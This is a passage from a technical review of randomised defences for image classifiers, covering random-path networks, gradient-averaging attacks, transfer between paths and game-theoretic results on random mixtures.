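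The two columns rise together, and Wang and colleagues conclude that gradient spread is closely related to the strength of the defence. The relationship is far from proportional. Going from no defence to a spread of 0.52 stops hardly any extra attacks, while going from Gaussian noise to the smallest switching network raises the spread by 15% and the share of failed attacks by 21 percentage points. If the mean slope were the same in both, a 15% larger spread would require only about a third more draws. So the switching network probably either benefits from something other than the amount of noise or has a much smaller mean slope. The table doesn't give the mean slope, so we can't calculate $\rho$ or how much computation a proper attack would need.

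In a plot of 200 gradients for a single pixel value, the gradients cluster around one peak with activation pruning, dropout and Gaussian noise, but that single peak is less obvious with random switching, as one would expect if different paths have different slopes. This is encouraging for the defence, though one pixel value is very limited evidence.

The adaptive tests, in which averaging ten gradients per step barely helped the attacker, are harder to interpret. The group lists a step size of 0.1 for its 100-step PGD attacks, more than three times the largest perturbation limit in these tests (8/255, or about 0.031). If both numbers use the same scale, every step moves each pixel value to one edge of the allowed range. The final image then depends only on the last step, so the attack doesn't average over its steps.

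In the example with $\rho$ = 0.2, such an attack would move a pixel value 16% of the way to the limit with one draw and 47% with ten, so averaging should have helped a lot. It didn't, which suggests either that $\rho$ is much smaller for this network, in which case the attack would need much more computation, or that the average direction does little damage to any particular path, in which case the defence would be good. The same attack succeeded every time against the noise-based defences at 8/255, so large steps don't prevent success when the draws mostly agree. Wang and colleagues warn that a defence that seems insensitive to averaging may not be resistant to it.

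### Random filters and random weights

Some newer defences closely related to path selection resample part of the network from a continuous distribution, so the number of possible versions is unlimited.

Dong and Xu, in *Adversarial Robustness via Random Projection Filters* (2023), replace three quarters of the filters in a network's first convolutional layer with filters whose weights are random, redrawn on every run and never trained. They train the remaining filters and all later layers to work with these random filters, using the same two-draw training as random normalisation. When all the first-layer filters were random, clean accuracy fell from 83.79% to 73.60%, and when only a tenth were random, the network was less robust.

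*Adversarial Robustness through Random Weight Sampling*, by Ma, Dong and Xu, multiplies the input to one layer by random weights. It sets a lower limit on their standard deviation to stop training from removing the randomness. Without that limit, training made the weights almost constant, and accuracy under PGD fell from 69.48% to 54.59%.

Neither paper's main results include an averaged-gradient attack. Both papers test PGD with up to 100 steps and find that accuracy hardly changes. With random weights, it stays within one percentage point of 69% from ten steps onwards. But the attack Ma, Dong and Xu describe draws the random weights once, uses them for every step, and redraws them only for the network's final prediction (the first row of the table on step sizes). More steps therefore fit the perturbation more closely to that one draw and give the attacker no information about the others.

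Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional Adversarial Loss*, tested whether the random filters need to change. They drew 11 sets of filters in advance, trained a network with each, and took a majority vote, which always gives the same answer for the same image. They compared this with a vote over 30 fresh draws of the original defence. The fixed version was slightly better on every measure, with 63.02% versus 62.49% accuracy under 20-step PGD, so fresh randomness added nothing to the measured robustness. The comparison is imperfect because each of the 11 networks was trained with its own filters, and it is unclear how the attack handled the vote.

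### Signs that the attacks were weak

Dong and colleagues tested random normalisation with several attacks, and some attacks that should be stronger lowered accuracy less than weaker ones. The two later papers show the same pattern. All the figures below are percentage accuracies for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack | CW | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, adversarially trained | 81.84 | 52.16 | 47.69 | 78.46 | 0.35 |
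| Random normalisation | 84.29 | 60.69 | 65.61 | 84.45 | 76.73 |
| Random projection filters | 83.79 | 61.27 | 64.38 | 83.60 | 79.43 |
| Random weights, almost constant after training | 83.64 | 54.59 | 54.99 | 82.43 | 78.39 |
| Random weights, with the lower limit | 83.69 | 69.48 | 73.56 | 82.93 | 82.45 |

All the random networks are more accurate under AutoAttack than under PGD, but the gap nearly disappears when training has made the random weights almost constant. This suggests that the randomness causes the gap.

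This is probably because AutoAttack drops an image as soon as one of its four attacks gets a wrong label. That saves time without weakening the attack on a fixed network, but a network with random paths may give the wrong label only for the path it happened to draw. If a perturbation fools only 10% of the paths, there is an 88% chance that at least one of 20 tries gives a wrong label and ends the attack. The next draw will still classify the image correctly 90% of the time.

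In the supplement to the random-normalisation paper, Dong and colleagues measure the effect of stopping early by running PGD in two ways on the same ResNet-18. Accuracy was 59.79% when the attack always took 20 steps and 78.58% when it stopped at the first wrong label. They call the second attack "relatively weak" and include it only to match the tests of random precision. It is the supplement's only "adaptive" attack, and there is no averaged-gradient test there either. AutoAttack has a separate version for random defences that averages gradients over repeated draws. Dong and colleagues don't say which version they ran, but the results look like those of the standard one.

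The CW (Carlini and Wagner) attack searches for the smallest change that alters the label. The random-normalisation network classified 16 more images in 10,000 correctly under this attack than it did on clean images. The difference is presumably chance variation in the random draws, and the attack had no effect. The attack was badly tuned. CW has no fixed perturbation limit, so a working version should fool the fixed network on nearly every image, yet that network kept 78.46% accuracy. In the random-weight tests, the part of the objective that rewards a wrong label was multiplied by only 0.0001.

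DeepFool also looks for a minimal change, and it stops just past the boundary between two classes, so almost any randomness will push the image back across. A high score against DeepFool is therefore weak evidence that a random defence works. The nearly constant random weights gained 78 points over the fixed network under DeepFool, but only 2.4 points under PGD.

The defences may still be useful despite these anomalies. Random normalisation is 8.5 points more accurate than the fixed network under PGD, and some of that gain may remain under a better attack. But the lowest result is the one to use, so the 65.61% under AutoAttack should be disregarded. The repeated anomalies also don't come from independent groups. Dong and Xu co-wrote all three papers, which use the same attack library. Ahmadi and colleagues, who followed their set-up, also found higher accuracy under AutoAttack than under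 PGD, even for the fixed vote.

Researchers often mistakenly believe that they have adapted an attack well enough to test a defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defences whose designers had already tried to test them with adaptive attacks.

### Noise with a structure

Newer work has not closed the gap in testing. In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) build on the observation that neurons in the cortex respond differently each time to the same stimulus. They add noise to one layer of a small network that classifies greyscale pictures of clothing. The network has a single path, but the experiment separates the amount of noise from its shape.

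One defence records how attacks change a layer's activations, then adds noise that varies most in the same directions. The layers up to that point are frozen, and the rest are retrained on clean images with the noise switched on. Under PGD with a limit of 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, accuracy was 35% with this noise, 9% with noise of the same average variance spread equally in every direction, and 0% with no noise.

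The amount of noise was the same in both noisy networks, so the large difference must come from its shape. Retraining with noise in the attack's directions may have moved the boundary between classes further from the images, which would be a lasting gain. Or the noise may have hidden the gradient in exactly the directions the attacker needed, in which case averaging over draws of the noise would recover much of the gradient. Preble and colleagues report no attack that does this, so we can't tell from their results which explanation is right. A gradient-free attack did less damage than PGD, which is normal and a mildly good sign. Adversarial training still did better under PGD at a limit of 0.1, with 74% accuracy compared with 57%.

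### A test that would settle the dispute

For some noise-based defences, a proof limits how far accuracy can fall under attack. *Building Compact and Robust Deep Neural Networks with Toeplitz Matrices* (2021) reports tests in which the attack averaged 80 noise draws per step, and notes that far more draws would lower the accuracy, though never below a proved minimum. The random-path designs covered so far have no such minimum, so experiments have to determine how far their accuracy can fall.

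The best network to start with is the switching network with 10 channels per block, because it has only 100 paths and the attacker can average the gradient over all of them. The exact average takes 100 evaluations per step, only ten times as many as Wang's group used, and has no sampling noise. A long attack with small steps and several random starts would then show how much robustness remains without that noise.

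With a million paths, the tester can't compute an exact average, but can raise the number of gradients per image in stages, from 1,000 to 10,000 and then 100,000. The attack should draw new paths at every step, take smaller steps as the number of gradients grows, and not stop early. The tester would score each finished image on several hundred fresh paths. At 100,000 gradients per image, attacking 1,000 images would take 100 million gradients, slightly fewer than Dong and colleagues used to train their network.

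The tester also needs the same network's fixed-path accuracy as a baseline. If accuracy with random paths keeps falling towards that baseline as the budget grows, random selection has only increased the computation the attack needs. If accuracy levels off well above the baseline, the paths probably have different weaknesses. Accuracy could also level off because the attack has stopped making progress, so the tester should first run the sampled attack on the 100-path network and check that it lowers accuracy as much as the exact attack does.

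## Whether an attack made on one path works on another

More computation helps an attacker only if some perturbation fools a large share of the paths. Whether such a perturbation exists depends on how similarly the paths respond to the same change in an image. Designers of random-path networks often measure this by attacking one path and testing the result on another. This test is useful but incomplete, because a white-box attacker can target many paths at once. A perturbation made for two paths together may fool both, even if attacks made on either one alone fail on the other.

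### Two paths and one perturbation

Let $g_a$ and $g_b$ be the gradients of the loss on paths $a$ and $b$ at the same image, and let $\phi$ be the angle between them. A small perturbation $\delta$ changes the loss on path $b$ by about $g_b \cdot \delta$. Suppose the attacker targets path $a$ and may move the image a total distance $\varepsilon$, measured as ordinary Euclidean length. The best small step is along $g_a$, so $\delta = \varepsilon\, g_a / \|g_a\|_2$, and the two losses change by

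$$\Delta \ell_a \approx \varepsilon \|g_a\|_2, \qquad \Delta \ell_b \approx \varepsilon \|g_b\|_2 \cos\phi$$

A direct attack on path $b$ would have raised its loss by $\varepsilon\|g_b\|_2$, so the cosine is the fraction of that increase that the attack on $a$ produces. The attack on $a$ has no effect on $b$ if the gradients are at right angles, and it lowers $b$'s loss if they point in opposite directions.

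When the limit is on the change to each pixel value, the attacker uses only the signs of the slopes in $g_a$. The fraction of the effect that carries over to path $b$ is $2q-1$, where $q$ is the share of path $b$'s total slope that lies in pixel values where the two gradients have the same sign. For example, 20% of the effect carries over if $q$ is 60%.

An attacker who knows both paths can do better by stepping in the direction halfway between the two gradients. This direction makes an angle of $\phi/2$ with each gradient, so the attack has a fraction $\cos(\phi/2) = \sqrt{(1+\cos\phi)/2}$ of its full effect on each path.

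| Cosine between the gradients | Effect on path $b$ of an attack on path $a$ | Effect on each path of an attack on both |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 87% |
| 0 | 0% | 71% |
| −0.5 | −50% | 50% |
| −1 | −100% | 0% |

When the gradients of two paths have a cosine of zero, a transfer test would show perfect protection, but an attack made on both paths together keeps 71% of its strength on each. Such a joint attack gets weaker on each path as the number of paths at right angles grows, but two-path transfer tests don't measure this.

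These formulas treat the loss as a straight slope. To allow for curvature, call a loss $\beta$-smooth if its gradient changes by at most $\beta$ times the distance moved. The true change in path $b$'s loss then lies within $\beta\varepsilon^2/2$ of the straight-line estimate:

$$\varepsilon\|g_b\|_2\cos\phi - \tfrac{1}{2}\beta\varepsilon^2 \;\le\; \Delta\ell_b \;\le\; \varepsilon\|g_b\|_2\cos\phi + \tfrac{1}{2}\beta\varepsilon^2$$

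If $\varepsilon = 1$, the gradient has length 1 and the cosine is zero, an attack on path $a$ can raise the loss on path $b$ by at most 0.1 when $\beta$ is 0.2. When $\beta$ is 4, the increase can be as large as 2, which is twice the linear effect of attacking path $b$ directly. So the angle between two gradients at the original image is a poor guide to transfer when the loss curves sharply.

### A bound on transfer

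Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *TRS*, a different group from the one behind DVERGE, used the same ingredients to bound how often one perturbation fools two models. They count a perturbation as transferring if both models label the clean image correctly and both mislabel the attacked one. For models $a$ and $b$, the probability of this is at most

$$\frac{\xi_a + \xi_b}{\ell_{\min} - \varepsilon B\left(1 + \sqrt{\frac{1+\bar S}{2}}\right) - \beta\varepsilon^2}$$

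Here $\xi_a$ and $\xi_b$ are the models' average losses on clean images, $\bar S$ is the largest cosine between their gradients over all images and labels, and $\ell_{\min}$ is the smallest loss either model gives to a wrong label. The theorem assumes that both losses are $\beta$-smooth everywhere, that no gradient is longer than $B$, and that the perturbation's Euclidean length is at most $\varepsilon$, which must be small enough to keep the denominator positive.

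The square root is the half-angle term from the joint attack. The proof uses only the size of the perturbation, not how the attacker found it, so the bound also covers an attacker who attacks both models at once.

Suppose, for illustration, that both average losses are 0.1, $\ell_{\min} = 2$, $\varepsilon B = 0.5$ and $\beta\varepsilon^2 = 0.1$. With identical gradients, the bound is 22%. Making the gradients orthogonal lowers it only to 19%, and also halving $B$ lowers it to 14%. Shorter gradients make each model harder to attack by itself, so a low bound may mostly reflect the robustness of the individual models.

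The condition on $\varepsilon$ is also hard to meet. A single image that a model mislabels with high confidence is enough to bring $\ell_{\min}$ close to zero, which makes the denominator negative for any perturbation of practical concern. For real image classifiers, the theorem is more useful for identifying which factors matter than for calculating numerical values.

The probability that an attack transfers also has a lower bound, which for smooth models has roughly the form $C - k\sqrt{1-\underline{S}}$, where $\underline{S}$ is the smallest cosine between the two models' gradients and $C$ and $k$ are positive constants. If the gradients are similar everywhere and the attack works on one model, it must often work on the other.

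Another theorem in *TRS* gives a reason to expect attacks to transfer between any two accurate classifiers. Suppose there are two classes, each classifier errs on at most a share $e$ of clean images, and an attack fails on the first with probability at most $d$. Let $\rho$ measure how far the distribution of attacked images is from that of clean ones. Then the attack fails on the second classifier with probability at most $d + 2e + \rho$. With $d = 0$, $e = 5\%$ and $\rho = 10\%$, it succeeds at least 80% of the time. However, $\rho$ can be close to 1 even when people can't see the perturbation, and the theorem then guarantees little or nothing.

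### Low cosines without smoothness

*TRS* tested whether making gradients dissimilar is enough to stop an attack on one network from working on another. The networks were small CIFAR-10 models, trained in sets whose outputs are averaged, with a penalty on the absolute cosine between their gradients. Minimising the plain cosine would push the gradients towards opposite directions, making the networks contradict each other. A second penalty kept the gradients small, either at the training images or at the point in a small region around each one where the gradient was largest.

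| Penalties used in training | Accuracy under one-step FGSM, limit 0.02 | Accuracy under 50-step PGD, limit 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Similar gradients only | 56.1% | 0.0% |
| Similar gradients, and long gradients at the images | 35.8% | 15.7% |
| Similar gradients, and long gradients anywhere nearby | 44.2% | 50.5% |

With the cosine penalty alone, the networks looked most robust under the weak attack but had no robustness under the strong one, even at half the perturbation limit. Two networks can have almost the same boundary between classes and still have gradients at right angles nearly everywhere, if their boundaries zigzag differently around the same surface. A perturbation that goes slightly past one boundary then also crosses the other.

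This is a reason for caution when judging paths by gradient angles. A penalty on similar gradients did help the filters in *DRIFT*, but their training also included PGD attacks, which may have provided some of the smoothness. Even with both penalties, the networks in *TRS* kept only 15.1% accuracy under PGD at a limit of 0.02 (about 5/255).

### What the choice of normalisation changes

Dong and colleagues extended the bound to networks that differ only in their normalisation layers. They assume that the two networks have the same loss function and weights, and that the loss responds identically to the outputs of the normalisation layer. Let $g$ be the gradient with respect to those outputs and $\hat g$ the gradient with respect to the layer's inputs. For batch normalisation, $\|\hat g\| = (|\gamma|/\sigma)\|g\|$. For normalisation computed from each image, over groups of $G$ values,

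$$\|\hat g\|^2 = \frac{\gamma^2}{\sigma^2}\Big(\|g\|^2 - \tfrac{1}{G}\langle \mathbf{1}, g\rangle^2 - \tfrac{1}{G}\langle g, \hat Y\rangle^2\Big)$$

where $\hat Y$ holds the normalised values and $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones. The two subtracted terms have a simple meaning. Subtracting the image's own mean cancels any perturbation that shifts the whole group equally, and dividing by its own standard deviation cancels one that stretches the group. The attacker loses both directions, so the gradient is shorter for the same $\gamma$ and $\sigma$. Dong and colleagues derive a similar advantage in smoothness, and find that smaller groups help more.

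This explains less about random choice than it seems to. The bound uses the larger of the two networks' gradient lengths, so pairing instance normalisation with batch normalisation gives the same bound as batch normalisation alone. By that reasoning, the best pair would be two normalisations that both work image by image, such as group and layer normalisation, but that pair did worst in Dong and colleagues' tests. The proof also has a gap, because they measure smoothness only along the gradient, while the original theorem needs it in every direction the attacker might choose.

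The angle between the gradients is a better explanation. Dong's group plotted the cosines for several pairs of networks. Batch normalisation and a variant that takes its batch statistics over groups of channels had much more similar gradients than batch and instance normalisation. The accuracy figures fit this pattern. Under 20-step PGD, choosing at random between two networks improved accuracy over the better fixed one by 1.0 point for group and layer normalisation, 3.5 points for layer and batch, and 8.5 points for instance and batch.

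### Transfer between paths of one network

Dong and colleagues also measured transfer between paths directly. They attacked one path of their random-normalisation ResNet-18, tested the adversarial examples on another, and counted how many of the 20 normalisation layers differed between the two. They sampled ten pairs of paths for each count. When ten layers differed, average accuracy was 61.09% with instance and batch normalisation.

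Two random paths differ in ten layers on average, and in six to fourteen layers about 96% of the time. This is why the 61.09% accuracy for paths that differ in ten layers is so close to the 60.69% the whole network scored under PGD.

Dong and colleagues compare it with the 52.16% of a fixed network with batch normalisation, but that network was also trained differently, so the gap can't be attributed to the random draw alone.

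Attacks transferred less well between separately trained networks than between paths. In Dong's seven-step PGD test, a network with layer normalisation kept 71.29% accuracy against attacks made on a batch-normalisation network and 74.34% against attacks made on an instance-normalisation network. Its clean accuracy was 79.81%, so it lost 7% to 11% of its correct answers, compared with about 28% for the paths that differed in ten layers. The two tests may not have used equally strong attacks, but greater transfer between paths makes sense because paths that share all their filters have more weaknesses in common. Cai's group, whose paths share whole layers, also found more transfer between paths than between separate networks.

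Fu and colleagues, whose masks select different weights from one random network, tested every combination of attacked mask and mask used for inference. Accuracy was clearly lowest when the two were the same. Their published averages allow a rough estimate of the gap. Under PGD on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 63.93% with random switching among six masks and about 48% for a typical mask attacked directly. If the attacker uses one mask throughout, inference uses that same mask a sixth of the time, so accuracy must be about 67% when the masks differ.

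The attack that averaged gradients over all six masks reduced accuracy to 57.59%, almost ten points below that estimate. On CIFAR-100, random switching similarly scored 41.01% under ordinary PGD but 35.98% when the attacker targeted the averaged prediction of all six masks. The lower score is still nine points above the fixed network's 26.94%, so the masks don't share all their weaknesses. But they share more than a transfer test between pairs of masks suggests.

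### Separate networks and noisy copies

*Breaking Transferability of Adversarial Samples with Randomness* (Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi, 2018) compares two extremes of randomised defence. The first trains a pool of networks from different random starting weights and answers each query with a random member. The second keeps one network and adds a little Gaussian noise to its weights before answering. The attacker knows one network completely but not the rest of the pool or the noise, and is therefore weaker than a white-box attacker.

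The attack searches for the smallest perturbation that gives a chosen wrong class a lead of at least $k$ over every other class. A larger $k$ pushes the image further past the boundary and makes the perturbation larger. These are the CIFAR-10 results:

| Required lead $k$ | Average length of perturbation | Accuracy of the attacked network | Accuracy of a random network from a pool of ten | Accuracy of the attacked network with noisy weights |
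|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.0% | 81.6% | 69.7% |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.0% | 78.9% | 8.9% |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.0% | 72.9% | 0.2% |
| 20 | 1.15 | 0.1% | 58.9% | 7.1% |

At $k = 0$, as in a DeepFool attack, the perturbation moves the image only just across the decision boundary. A copy of the network with noise added to its weights has nearly the same boundary as the original, so it appears robust to these attacks but fails when the perturbation is about 1.5 times as long. Separately trained networks resist much better, though they also fail more often as the perturbation grows. A transfer test with minimal perturbations therefore can't show whether two networks have different weaknesses or only slightly different boundaries.

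The pool's figures are also a little too high. Zhou and colleagues seem to have drawn the network to attack and the network to answer once per run, and the first row varied by only about one point over ten runs. If the two had been the same network in even one run, the average would have dropped to about 73% and the spread would have exceeded 20 points, as it did in some of the tests with larger pools. The 81.6% figure therefore leaves out the one-in-ten chance of a match, and the expected accuracy is nearer 73%.

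Pools of 20 and 50 networks did no better at $k = 0$, scoring 81.0% and 80.7%. Attacks transferred more easily between networks trained on German traffic signs, where the pool of ten scored 73.5% at $k = 0$ and 41.7% at $k = 20$. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a smaller spread in the weights of those networks. That may be right, but the spread in weights is only an indirect measure of how differently the networks classify, because reordering the units in a layer can change the weights a lot without changing the classifier.

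They also let the attacker fool ten networks together, then defended with a different random ten from a pool of 100. The defence held at $k = 0$ but weakened at higher values, especially from $k = 10$ upwards. Fooling ten networks at once took a much larger perturbation than fooling one, which would protect the defender if perturbation size were limited.

### When random variants help the attacker

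Randomness can also make an attack transfer better, if the attacker is the one who uses it. Li, Bai and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Transferable Adversarial Examples via Ghost Networks*, wanted to fool networks they had no access to, using only one trained network of their own. They created random variants of it without any further training. A residual network computes each block's output as $x_{l+1} = x_l + F(x_l)$. Li's group multiplied the first term by a random number $\lambda_l$:

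$$x_{l+1} = \lambda_l x_l + F(x_l), \qquad \lambda_l \sim U[1-\Lambda,\, 1+\Lambda]$$

For a ResNet-50 they set $\Lambda = 0.22$, enough to lower its accuracy by about 10%. For networks without skip connections, they dropped random activations throughout. They then ran a ten-step iterative attack, much like PGD, with a perturbation limit of 8/255 on 5,000 ImageNet images and tested the resulting images on other networks.

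| What the attacker uses at each of the ten steps | Different variants in total | Relative computation | Average success on other networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original ResNet-50 | 0 | 1 | 16.3% |
| The same random variant every time | 1 | 1 | 8.4% |
| A new variant | 10 | 1 | 23.4% |
| The average of the same ten variants | 10 | 10 | 28.8% |
| The average of ten new variants | 100 | 10 | 35.9% |

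A single variant is a worse network than the original, and a perturbation fitted to it transfers badly. Changing the variant at every step takes no extra computation and produces perturbations that transfer better than those made on the original network. As with plain PGD against random defences, this favours directions that work on many variants, which are more likely to work on other networks too.

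The variants' predicted probabilities on clean images, the usual measure of similarity, differed from one another at least as much as those of separately trained ResNet-50s. When the attacker could attack three networks at each step, attacks made on 30 variants of one ResNet-50 succeeded 38.3% of the time on average across nine target networks, compared with 33.6% for attacks made on three separately trained ResNet-50s. Differing predictions on clean images are therefore weak evidence that paths will resist the same attack.

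Li and colleagues also added random variants of the attacker's models to the winning attack from the 2017 NeurIPS contest. This raised the attack's success rate against the random resizing and padding defence of Xie's group from 43.2% to 52.3%.

A published multi-path network gives an attacker many variants, all working classifiers. Their usefulness for attacking other models depends on how the paths were trained. Li's group derived all its variants from one network, so they probably shared many weaknesses. Paths trained to have different weaknesses may have no strong attack direction in common for the attacker to find.

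A white-box attacker can average over paths drawn from the same distribution as the one the network uses to answer, so with enough draws, only real disagreement between the paths limits the attack. An attacker who averages over variants of a substitute model has no such assurance, because the target may have weaknesses the substitute lacks. The modest success rates in the table are for this harder task, so they are weak evidence of how well a white-box attacker would do.

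### How low transfer has to be

Transfer between the network's own paths hardly matters if the attacker doesn't have the weights. The attacker then has to make the perturbation on another model, so the defender needs low transfer from any substitute the attacker could build.

If the attacker has the weights but targets only one path, the network's error rate is close to the average error rate of the other paths on images made to fool that path. Choosing paths at random is worthwhile against this attacker if that average is below the error rate of the best fixed network under direct attack.

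A white-box attacker who targets all the paths sets the highest standard. Let $z$ be the share of paths that mislabel an attacked image. The attacker's expected success is the average of $z$ over images, and the chance that two independently drawn paths are both wrong is the average of $z^2$. If $\tau$ is an upper limit on that chance for every allowed perturbation, then

$$\big(\mathbb{E}[z]\big)^2 \le \mathbb{E}[z^2] \le \tau, \qquad \text{so} \quad \mathbb{E}[z] \le \sqrt{\tau}$$

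A 10% limit on joint failures thus allows the attacker to succeed up to 32% of the time, for instance with perturbations that each fool 32% of the paths. An upper bound on transfer is therefore not a bound on the error rate. Even with very many paths and no errors on clean images, the 19% in the invented example above would guarantee only that the attacker succeeds less than about 44% of the time.

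The best fixed CIFAR-10 network in Bunzel's survey mislabels about 25% of images under AutoAttack. To guarantee the same error rate by analysing pairs of paths, a designer would have to show that no allowed perturbation makes two random paths both fail more than about 6% of the time. Dong's paths mislabel 39% of images when the attack was made on a path that differs in ten layers, compared with 48% for Dong's fixed baseline network. But the 39% is for an attack on a single path, and a joint attack could only raise it.

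## Whether a random mixture can be more robust than a fixed classifier

A random mixture answers each query with one of its members $f_1, \dots, f_M$, choosing $f_i$ with probability $\alpha_i$. A multi-path network under random-path deployment is a mixture with one member for every path. As before, the expected accuracy on an attacked image is the total probability of the members that are still right:

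$$L(\delta) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} \alpha_i\, \mathbb{1}\big[f_i(x+\delta) = y\big]$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The attacker wants the allowed $\delta$ that makes $L$ smallest. The adversarial risk is the average of $1-L(\delta)$ over all images, using that $\delta$ for each image. It equals one minus the robust accuracy under a perfect attack, and the theorems below are about this risk.

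A random mixture can be more robust than all of its members but less robust than some other fixed classifier. Much of the apparent disagreement in the theory comes from comparing mixtures with different sets of fixed classifiers.

### A pair that no single perturbation can fool

Suppose two linear classifiers give an image the scores $0.8 + d_1$ and $0.8 + d_2$, and each classifies the image correctly when its score is positive. The attacker can choose any perturbation $(d_1, d_2)$ whose Euclidean length is at most 1. The mixture uses each classifier with probability $1/2$.

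| Perturbation | First score | Second score | Expected accuracy of the mixture | Sum of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.80 | 100% | 1.60 |
| (−1, 0) | −0.20 | 0.80 | 50% | 0.60 |
| (0, −1) | 0.80 | −0.20 | 50% | 0.60 |
| (−0.71, −0.71) | 0.09 | 0.09 | 100% | 0.19 |

An attacker who knows which member will answer can always fool that member. Fooling both at once requires lowering both scores by 0.8, which takes a perturbation of length $0.8\sqrt{2} \approx 1.13$. This exceeds the limit, so an attacker who doesn't know which member will answer can fool only one of them, and the mixture keeps 50% accuracy on this image.

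The averaged-gradient attack gives an accuracy of 100%, twice the true figure. The two gradients have equal length, so their average points along the diagonal, and the attack ends at (−0.71, −0.71), where both members are still right. More random draws wouldn't help, because the average is already exact, and a longer search wouldn't help, because the attack has already reached the maximum of the average loss. With the usual logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-\text{score}})$, the average loss is 0.65 at that point and 0.58 at (−1, 0). Moving the input close to both members' boundaries raises the average loss more than moving it across one of them, but only a crossing changes a label. Attacking either member alone would have given the true figure.

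A fixed classifier that always runs both members and adds their scores does better than the mixture here. Its total is $1.6 + d_1 + d_2$, which never falls below $1.6 - \sqrt{2} \approx 0.19$, so no allowed perturbation fools it on this image. On another image, the mixture can do better. If the scores start at 1.2 and 0.1, the attacker can't fool the first member, so the mixture keeps 50% accuracy. But the sum starts at 1.3, and the attacker can push it down to −0.11.

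### Attack and defence as a game

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) treat the problem in *Randomization matters* as a zero-sum game between a defender who picks a classifier and an attacker who picks a perturbation for every input. Their first theorem is that the game has no Nash equilibrium if both players must make fixed choices, meaning that at least one player can always gain by changing their choice alone.

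The theorem applies when there are two classes, either of which can occur at any input, and the classifier is the sign of a continuous function. It also requires a penalty on the attacker, equal to a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 multiplied by either the share of inputs moved or the average distance moved. With this penalty, the attacker moves only the inputs close enough to the boundary to cross it. The defender's best reply is to change the labels in the strip near the boundary, which gives the attacker a reason to change the attack. Without the penalty, the game can have a trivial equilibrium in which the attacker pushes every input towards the boundary, even where this achieves nothing, and the defender can't improve.

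The second theorem is the one people cite in favour of randomness. Take any fixed classifier $h_1$, find the best attack on it, and let $h_2$ be the best classifier for the attacked data. Then a mixture that uses $h_1$ with probability $\alpha$ and $h_2$ otherwise has a strictly lower penalised risk than $h_1$ alone, provided that

$$\max(\lambda,\, 1-\lambda) < \alpha < 1$$

This is for the penalty on the share of inputs moved, and Pinot and colleagues prove a similar result for the penalty on distance.

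The theorem depends heavily on the condition on $\alpha$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the mixture must use $h_1$ more than 90% of the time. A perturbation that fools only $h_2$ then succeeds less than 10% of the time, which doesn't make up for the attacker's penalty of 0.1 for moving an input, so the attacker does better without it. An ordinary white-box attacker has no such penalty and would make the perturbation anyway. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the permitted range of $\alpha$ shrinks to nothing, so the theorem guarantees no gain against the kind of attacker used in the experiments. It also shows only that for every fixed classifier some mixture is more robust, which is weaker than showing that a single mixture is more robust than every fixed classifier.

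Pinot and colleagues turned the construction into a training method called boosted adversarial training. They train the first network by ordinary adversarial training, generate adversarial images against it, and train the second network on those images without attacking the second network. Their mixture uses the first network 80% of the time. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it scored 55% under 100 steps of averaged-gradient PGD, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone. Its clean accuracy was three points lower. On CIFAR-100, the mixture scored 40%, compared with 26% for adversarial training alone. Because the mixture has only two networks, they could compute the average exactly, so the attack was not weakened by using too few random draws.

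Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, dropped the penalty and let both players randomise. They require a loss that is bounded, never negative and upper semicontinuous in the input, and the plain count of errors qualifies if each classifier's score is continuous. Under these conditions, the order of play doesn't matter:

$$\inf_{\mu}\, \max_{Q}\; \mathbb{E}[\ell] \;=\; \max_{Q}\, \inf_{\mu}\; \mathbb{E}[\ell]$$

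Here $\mu$ is the defender's distribution over classifiers and $Q$ is any distribution of attacked data the attacker can reach within the perturbation limit. The lowest risk a random classifier can achieve against an attacker who knows $\mu$ equals the highest risk an attacker can force without seeing the classifier. The game therefore always has approximate equilibria. An exact equilibrium exists if the defender mixes a finite set of classifiers, such as the paths of a trained network.

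In the two-classifier example, the defender chooses between the classifiers with equal probability, and the attacker does the same between (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Each succeeds half the time whatever the other does, so neither can gain by changing strategy.

This gives mixtures a theoretical basis, but the theorem allows the best fixed classifier to do as well as the best random one. In an example that Meunier and colleagues use to motivate randomness, a mixture has a lower risk than either of its two classifiers but a higher risk than another fixed classifier. Half the data belongs to class −1 and lies at the point 0 on a line. The other half belongs to class +1 and is split equally between −1 and 1. The attacker can move any point by up to 1. One classifier in the mixture predicts +1 below −0.5, and the other predicts +1 above 0.5. The attacker can make either one wrong on every point, so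 each has a risk of 1, while an equal mixture has a risk of 3/4. A fixed classifier that always predicts −1 has a risk of 1/2.

They also gained little on CIFAR-10, where training up to four ResNet-18 networks against attacks on the current mixture improved on adversarial training by just over one percentage point. Training took about four times as long with two networks and twelve times as long with four.

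### When a fixed classifier does as well

Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, prove that the example above reflects a general result for two classes. For every random classifier, there is a fixed one whose adversarial risk is no higher. The theorem covers an ordinary white-box attacker, who faces no penalty. It also requires the classifiers to meet a technical condition, which neural networks with continuous activations satisfy.

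Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the random classifier outputs +1 at $x$. For any threshold $t$ between 0 and 1, define a fixed classifier that outputs +1 when $p(x) > t$. Against a point of class +1, the attacker moves to where $p$ takes its lowest value, $p_{\min}$. The random classifier then errs with probability $1 - p_{\min}$. The fixed classifier errs when $t \ge p_{\min}$, which holds for a fraction $1 - p_{\min}$ of thresholds. The same argument works for class −1. The average risk of the fixed classifiers over all thresholds therefore equals the risk of the random one, so at least one fixed classifier is as robust as the random one or more so.

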